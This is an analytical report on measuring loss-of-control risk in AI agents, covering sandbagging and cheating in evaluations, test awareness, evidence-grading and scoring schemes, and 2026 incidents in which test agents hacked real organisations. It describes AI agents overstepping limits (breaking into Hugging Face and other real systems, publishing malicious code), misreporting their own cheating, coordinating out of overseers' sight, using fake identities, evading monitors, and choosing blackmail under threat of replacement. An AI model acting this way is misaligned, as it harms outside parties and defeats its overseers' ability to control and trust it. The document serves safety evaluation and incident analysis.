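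Training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a tester who treated any rise as proof of sandbagging would wrongly accuse some of them. But if a model's score rises from 40% to 55% after training, the developer should compare the 55% with its threshold, whatever the reason for the rise. The reason matters for deciding how far to trust the model. The honest models' gains are further evidence that ordinary tests miss some capability. Outside testers will often be unable to use this method, because it requires permission to train the model and a correct solution to the task.

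Newer evidence comes from models that have a reason to sandbag but are not instructed to. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues told models that they would not be released if they scored above a certain level, and compared their accuracy with and without this limit. In another test, they asked questions about hazardous subjects under two prompts, one describing a monitored evaluation and the other describing unmonitored use. The 13 models averaged only 0.18 for sandbagging, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second test may overstate sandbagging, since a model that is just more cautious when it believes someone is watching would show the same difference between the two prompts.

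### Scores that are too high

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability tests. The institute counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules, and achieves the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit (definition quoted in Data Privacy + Security Insider's *frontier model evaluations show they cheat*, 2026). The term doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive anyone.

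The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting security flaws. Nobody told the models to cheat, but all five did. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%), GPT-5.5 (11.4%), Claude Opus 4.7 (9.1%) and Claude Mythos Preview (7.8%). If each model had about 475 runs, the difference between the two highest rates could easily be chance, but the difference between the highest and lowest probably isn't. The true rates could be higher if the automated monitor missed some cases.

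Cheating can't have inflated the scores by more than these rates. Suppose a model succeeds in 50% of runs and cheats in 14%. Even if every cheating run succeeded and would otherwise have failed, the model would still have succeeded in 36% without cheating. This limit is much less reassuring if the cheating is concentrated in the hardest tasks, because those determine the top of the scale. That is probably why METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

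Counting a cheating run as a failure makes sense when measuring the skill the task was designed to test. But an agent trying to escape human control would not follow a tester's rules, so success by a forbidden method is also evidence of a relevant capability. A precursor test should therefore report two success rates, one counting only permitted methods and one counting any method.

Faulty tasks may make cheating more likely. In one case, AISI made a setup error that left a task impossible to solve, and the model tried to get into AISI's testing infrastructure from outside. AISI thinks the attempt, which set off a security alert, might have succeeded against weaker security.

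Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal what they had done. They described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases, and often said an action was permitted when it met the definition of cheating. Models' written reasoning has also become less dependable as evidence, since Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases. Testers therefore have to examine the model's actions. The US government's testing body, CAISI, has found that agents can use their tools to cheat, and has built software to search its past transcripts for cheating.

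More capable models did not clearly cheat more often. AISI thinks cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, which suggests that they could reduce it. But the same rate of cheating could cause more harm in a more capable model, which may find shortcuts that are harder to detect. Test results would then be less reliable, because more inflated scores would go uncorrected.

### When the model recognises the test

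Evaluation awareness can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the runs that it takes for real work and 1% of those that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 70% of tests, the tester will measure a rate of

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%

which is little more than a third of the rate in real use. Now suppose the model treats recognised tests as a game and breaks the rule in 10% of them, but in only 1% of real work. The tester will measure 7.3%, more than seven times the real rate. Knowing how often a model recognises tests is therefore not enough to correct the result. The tester also has to know how its behaviour changes.

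Recent models are fairly good at recognising their situation when asked. Huang and colleagues showed models data or system logs and asked whether they came from early training, fine-tuning, testing or public use. They also asked agents whether any of the files around them was a monitoring program and, if so, which one. The models averaged 0.71 out of 1 on the two tests. A model that guessed would score about 0.25 on the question with four options, so the average doesn't mean that models recognise 71% of tests. Models that can answer when asked also may not raise the question themselves and act on the answer. In the 2,700 transcripts from before December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found only a few cases in which a model noticed a test and acted differently.

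Tests are also hard to disguise. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported running an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This was one agent in one environment, but it suggests that removing obvious signs of a test is not enough to disguise it.

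A test can also be unrepresentative because it restricts the model's options. In a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, models facing replacement could protect their goals only by doing something harmful, such as blackmail. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, one of the researchers, Lynch, acknowledges that the team removed other options until the harmful one was the best remaining. But he denies that they told the models to do it, since a model could always accept being replaced. His colleague Hubinger adds that they presented the work as a stress test, not as normal use. This is a fair defence of the experiment as evidence that models can choose blackmail under pressure. But the experiment doesn't measure how often they would do so in an ordinary office, where an agent could usually complain to someone or ask for help.

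### Grading the evidence

Uuk and colleagues reviewed these weaknesses systematically in October 2026. They took 19 studies of the eight properties on their list of precursors. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 pairs of study and property to assess. Three of the researchers scored each pair on three kinds of validity:

- Construct validity: does the study measure the property it claims to measure?
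- Content validity: does it cover all the important parts of that property?
- External validity: would the result hold in real use?

Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A study's evidence was rated "speculative" if any score was "insufficient". If none was "insufficient" and at least two were "reasonable", the property was rated "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on whether the evidence was for or against it. In all other cases, the property was rated "weakly" plausible or implausible.

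For autonomous replication, the Fudan University study and RepliBench got the same scores (one "reasonable" and two cautions), but their results conflicted, which made the verdict "speculative". A property whose only study was badly designed would get the same verdict, so the label doesn't distinguish poor evidence from conflicting evidence.

The table gives the verdict for each property and the verdicts the researchers think a stricter or more generous rater might have reached.

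| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Stricter rater | More generous rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
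| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This is a grade for the strength of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. If every frontier model had a certain property but all the studies of it were badly designed, the grade would still be "speculative". Better studies could change the grade even if the models stayed the same. The evidence for the most dangerous properties may never get a high grade, because a fully realistic test of whether a model can escape, for example, would be irresponsible.

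The review is also out of date as a description of current models. Its search for studies ended in August 2025, and it covers models only up to the middle of that year. Since then, the length of the tasks that agents can complete has grown from a few hours of human work to about a week.

Negative results go out of date fastest, because a later model may succeed where an earlier one failed. This makes the conclusion about situational awareness the most doubtful. It relies mainly on a 2025 study in which models failed such tests, and on two studies from 2024. The scores that Huang and colleagues measured on newer models are evidence against it. Uuk and colleagues were also cautious about positive results, because a model may recognise a public test from its training data without understanding its own situation. That is a good reason not to call the ability self-knowledge. But a model that remembers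 a test can still behave differently in it, so the test is unrepresentative whether or not the model understands its situation.

In one of the studies under review, models that had learned to exploit simple loopholes sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward function. They did so in fewer than 1% of trials, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour. The main doubt was whether similar reward hacking would occur without such artificial training. AISI has since found that models cheated at rates of 8% to 14%, which partly resolves that doubt, although breaking a test's rules is milder than rewriting a reward function.

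The scoring was somewhat subjective. All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 scores. Their agreement was only 0.24 on Fleiss' kappa, a common measure where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This figure understates their agreement, because nearly four-fifths of all ratings were "proceed with caution". Any two raters agreed about 73% of the time, but with ratings so similar, chance alone would have produced about 64%. Another measure, designed for such cases, gives 0.67. However, the raters had access to AI-written assessments, which may have made their judgements more alike.

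### Motive, capability and evasion in one score

In November 2026, Huang and colleagues proposed a way to combine such properties into one score, which Uuk and colleagues had chosen not to do. Like METR's division into means, motive and opportunity, it has three factors: misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and the ability to evade monitoring. They measure these through 13 aspects and 29 tasks, with every score between 0 and 1. Each factor is the average of its aspects, and the loss-of-control score is the product

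motive × capability × evasion

A model that scores 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.4 for evasion has a loss-of-control score of 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.112. A second model scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. Its average is higher, at 0.6 compared with 0.5, but its product is only 0.072, because a very capable model with little misaligned motive is less dangerous. If the second model's motive score rose to 0.2, its product would double to 0.144, above the first model's.

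Multiplying the three factors fits the idea that loss of control needs all of them at once. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17, but these scores are not probabilities. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 32% of the simulated cases that the researchers used to check the score.

The averages within each factor are harder to defend. A model with an extreme desire for power and no other misaligned motive would score 1 on one of the five motive aspects and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.2. A model with a mild tendency of 0.2 on all five would have the same average. If a single strong motive is enough to cause harm, the highest aspect score would be a better measure than the average.

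Some aspects also have little to do with escaping control. One of the two tests of "curiosity" counts how often a model asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, which most users would want. Across the models, the highest motive scores were for favouring AI over people and for sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety). Sycophancy can do harm, but it is very different from planning to evade human control.

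A model's settings also affect the results. Huang and colleagues compared versions of three Qwen models that reason before answering with versions that don't, and found that reasoning raised the motive scores by 18% to 33%. A test should therefore use the version that people will use, or it may misjudge a model's propensities as well as its capabilities.

### What the score predicts

Huang and colleagues checked the score against 20 simulated scenarios with 20 variants each, or 400 cases. In one scenario, an agent short of memory could shut down a competing agent. A model failed a case if it carried out the harmful action and a monitoring model did not detect the action.

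Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, which means a straight line accounts for about 71% of the variation in failure rates. For individual pairs of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57, which accounts for about 32%, and it ranged from 0.51 to 0.64 across the four groups of scenarios. The score is therefore better at ranking models overall than at identifying the situation in which a particular model will fail.

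Thirteen models are too few to measure the stronger correlation precisely. If they were an independent random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.95. The real uncertainty is larger because five of the models belong to the Qwen family and probably share much of their training.

The scenarios also test the same behaviours as the score. The researchers built each scenario from one aspect of each factor, such as power-seeking, autonomy and sabotage, and predicted its failure rate by multiplying the model's scores on those three aspects. So the correlation shows that short tests of certain behaviours predict the results of longer tests of the same behaviours. This is useful because a developer could run the short tests on every model and the longer simulations only on those that scored badly. But the correlation doesn't show that the 13 aspects are the ones that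 matter for a real loss of control.

At least one scenario came close to telling the model what to do, because the agent's instructions included keeping a hidden copy of some attack code. A model that complied may have been obeying a harmful instruction rather than acting on a motive of its own, which would make the failure closer to misuse.

GPT-4.1 was both the monitor and the judge that decided whether a harmful action had happened. The judge had more information, including what to look for and a full log of the agent's tool use. Even so, a model that could mislead GPT-4.1 as the monitor might also mislead it as the judge, and the case would then not count as a failure. The failure rates may therefore be too low for the models that are best at evasion. On the other hand, a newer monitor might have caught many of the failures.

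An experiment with Qwen3.5-27B is better evidence than a correlation that the motive score measures something real, because Huang and colleagues changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. They trained the model to reduce its three highest motive aspects, without using the 400 test cases, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. Training on all five aspects had the same effect but reduced the model's general ability more. The experiment covered only one model, however, and the outcome was still simulated.

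A stricter test would use scenarios written by people who had not seen the score. It would also compare the product of the factors with simpler predictors, such as the motive score alone, to check whether multiplying them improves the prediction.

Even that test would not show whether the score predicts a real loss of control, because none has happened. Real incidents offer a partial outside check, such as the unsanctioned actions that AISI found in a 2026 cyber exercise with seven models and 122 runs. Researchers could calculate the score for those seven models and see whether higher-scoring models misbehaved more often. With so few models, the correlation would have to be above about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

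## Unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations without anyone asking them to. The agents were taking cybersecurity tests, and the testers had switched off some of the safeguards used in public versions of the models. The incidents show that some precursors of loss of control have already appeared outside simulations.

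### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to turn a specified software flaw into a working attack and retrieve hidden text as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report, two models took part in the intrusion: GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI ran them without its cyber classifiers, in sandboxes meant to keep them off the open internet.

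Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for other ways to pass. They found they could leave each other messages in a shared software service, and then used a flaw in that service to reach the internet. They found login details online that Hugging Face users had exposed by accident. Between 11 and 13 July, they gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one machine to several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

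Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, worked at OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The instructions allowed the agents to exploit only the specified flaw, and the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. They joined anyway because they expected it to help the others on the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

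The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. But they thought an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had apparently never built that check. OpenAI reported a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is more convincing, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

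Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. On 19 July, an alert at OpenAI led staff to agents that were breaking into the company's own research systems. Staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, when they found that login details recovered from the agents matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. The attack was over by then, as many of the agents' runs had stopped around the start of 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face had cut off access on 13 July.

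OpenAI could have acted earlier. In May, agents in training were leaving notes for one another in the same service, and some used it to reach the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised against stopping it as unnecessary. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but a new message board appeared the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

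Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the training runs in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and could not rule out that the model had misled them. The main facts are still well supported because Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently, but the account of the agents' motives is less certain.

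### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, which had gone unnoticed since January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

The same outside partner built all four exercises. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the model could attack. Anthropic had switched off its cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the evaluation company Irregular had also made this mistake with some OpenAI models, which hacked a real target. Because these incidents have so much in common, they are weaker evidence of how widespread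 the problem is than their number suggests.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

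Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation, but it has since withdrawn that description. Its researchers edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and reran the model from different points in the transcript. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to interpret it as real. Anthropic concludes that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards carrying on.

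Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Better instructions might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but probably not the one involving Mythos 5. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the scenario.

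### Nineteen actions in AISI's cyber exercise

In late July, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks to compare the networks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

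Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. If they had been independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time. The other five models did not exceed their limits in any of their 44 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

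In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff shut down every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

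In October, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a follow-up analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. Its title refers to "alignment failures", which puts more of the responsibility on the model than the August report's "unsanctioned agent behaviour". AISI accepts that its own choices contributed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. But in other runs, the agent behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed. AISI couldn't establish when the agent understood that its targets were real.

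In September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks like the one on the open-source project more often than earlier OpenAI models. In Anthropic's own simulation of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The tests differ, so their results aren't directly comparable. But OpenAI's newer model did worse than its predecessors while Anthropic's newer models did better, which suggests that the problem doesn't simply grow with capability. Anthropic's rates may overstate how often models would harm real targets, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

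### Which precursors appeared

| Precursor | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI's exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting beyond the task | Yes, knowingly | Yes, though the prompts set no clear limits | Yes |
| Working for a long time | Several days, shared among many agents | 10 to 34 hours of work per run | Activity over about three days |
| Obtaining resources | Login details, outside storage and another customer's rented machine | Login details; one model looked for money but failed to get any | Accounts on public services |
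| Coordinating with other agents | About 1,200 agents | No | Some agents reused what earlier ones had left |
| Deceiving people | Little, mostly aimed at an automated scorer | Anthropic found no concealment, but outsiders installed a malicious package | Yes, with fake identities |
| Altering records | At least 7% of the transcripts studied, in small trials | No | One agent edited its public activity |
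| Self-replication | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Lasting independence | No | No | No |

Coordination is the biggest surprise in the table, because neither Bengio and colleagues nor Uuk and colleagues list it separately among their precursors. Coordination let the agents do things that none could have done alone. For example, one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others and divided the work of fooling the scorer among them.

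No agent stayed beyond human control for long, but some of the access they gained outlasted them. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the shared service. Later agents made similar use of the accounts left online during AISI's exercise. Tests of persistence usually check whether one agent or its copies can keep running. These cases suggest that testers should also check whether a new agent can use the access a terminated one left behind.

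### Faulty tests or a warning about control

Many people blamed the test conditions. Waseem Ahmed, an engineer quoted by IT Brief UK, said the AISI incident resulted from goal-seeking behaviour and was not a loss of control in the popular sense. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the July attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

There is good evidence that impossible tasks contributed. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that using the instructions and software that customers get could reduce the tendency to break into out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold.

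Even with that large reduction, the behaviour would not be negligible at scale. If 5% of runs went out of bounds without those protections and 0.05% with them, a million similar runs with the protections would still produce 500 cases. Ordinary users rarely ask for cyberattacks, so the real number could be much lower.

Another explanation comes from the theory of loss of control, which holds that an AI system needn't be malicious to seek access and resources, because they are useful for almost any goal. Mythos 5's behaviour in the package incident fits this closely. To publish the package, the model needed an email address, which required a phone number, which required money. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency, then stopped trying to pay when it found a free email service. Nobody had given it the goal of acquiring money. AISI likewise says that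 deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task".

Some agents in the Hugging Face attack also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, so that others could learn how to cheat. The attack therefore involved more than agents pursuing their own assignments too hard. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Training had encouraged some of this behaviour by sometimes rewarding agents that cheated successfully. In one training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe out-of-bounds systems became more common over time. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

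The theory explains more of the evidence than faulty tests do. Faulty tests help explain why the incidents happened when they did, but not why agents went past limits they recognised, or why Mythos 5 carried on despite strong signs that its targets were real. Still, the agents remained focused on passing tests, and people regained control in every case. The incidents are evidence of how a loss of control could begin, but not evidence that agents would try to stay out of human control once they had what the task required.

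The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That is implausible for the Hugging Face attack, because the victim disclosed it first, and for the case reported by AISI, because AISI is a government body that doesn't sell models.

### What earlier tests had predicted

By the spring of 2026, capability tests had shown that frontier models could escape poorly configured sandboxes and complete long attacks on simulated networks. Of these warnings, METR's conclusion that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment came closest to predicting what the July agents did. Those agents don't quite meet METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because they were running in tests that OpenAI had started, but they used the company's systems for days on a project it didn't know about.

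Propensity tests did much worse. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had tested four frontier models as coding assistants and found no confirmed case of them sabotaging safety research. That result could still be correct, since none of the summer's incidents was an attempt to sabotage research, but it did not show what a model would do with an impossible cyber task and an open internet connection. Anthropic says its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, and that it had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and could not be solved within its limits.

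Pre-release tests might miss such behaviour, and an earlier model had shown why. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Claude Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only after its initial review, when Anthropic was using the model internally. Long tasks on a network were hard to test in that 24-hour review.

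Tests of single agents are also a poor way to predict what a group will do. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a message board on its own. A test with 300 separate runs would have a 97% chance of missing this behavior. Among 20,000 agents running at once, there is an 86% chance that at least one starts a board, and the others may then join it. A better test would put an agent in contact with others that were already breaking the rules and measure how often it joined them.

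### What changed after the incidents

By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It removed the shared software service from its research sandboxes, strengthened the isolation around them and at first blocked all their outgoing connections. Its longer-term plan includes monitors that read models' written reasoning, better alignment training and a centralised process for responding to incidents.

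AISI used to allow internet access in its simulated networks by default, but staff now have to justify it. AISI is also adding checks that each task is solvable and monitors that can block an agent during a run. It is auditing past tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic has added live monitors, hardened its test environments, and set requirements for outside partners who run its models without cyber safeguards. Its pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution.

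These measures would probably have stopped the summer's incidents. According to Anthropic, its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour, and the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But a separate monitor that reads models' reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. OpenAI plans to rely partly on the same kind of monitoring, so it should check whether its monitors can be misled in this way.

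Most of the immediate changes contain agents or detect what they do, but do not change the model's tendency to overreach. Anthropic did find that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a new test, although it could not identify a single cause of the problem. Tighter containment could make cyber tests less realistic, since a real attacker can use the whole internet.

METR has called for independent investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's fixes address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The investigation at OpenAI took six days on site and did not cover training or the planned fixes. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information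 with the investigators.
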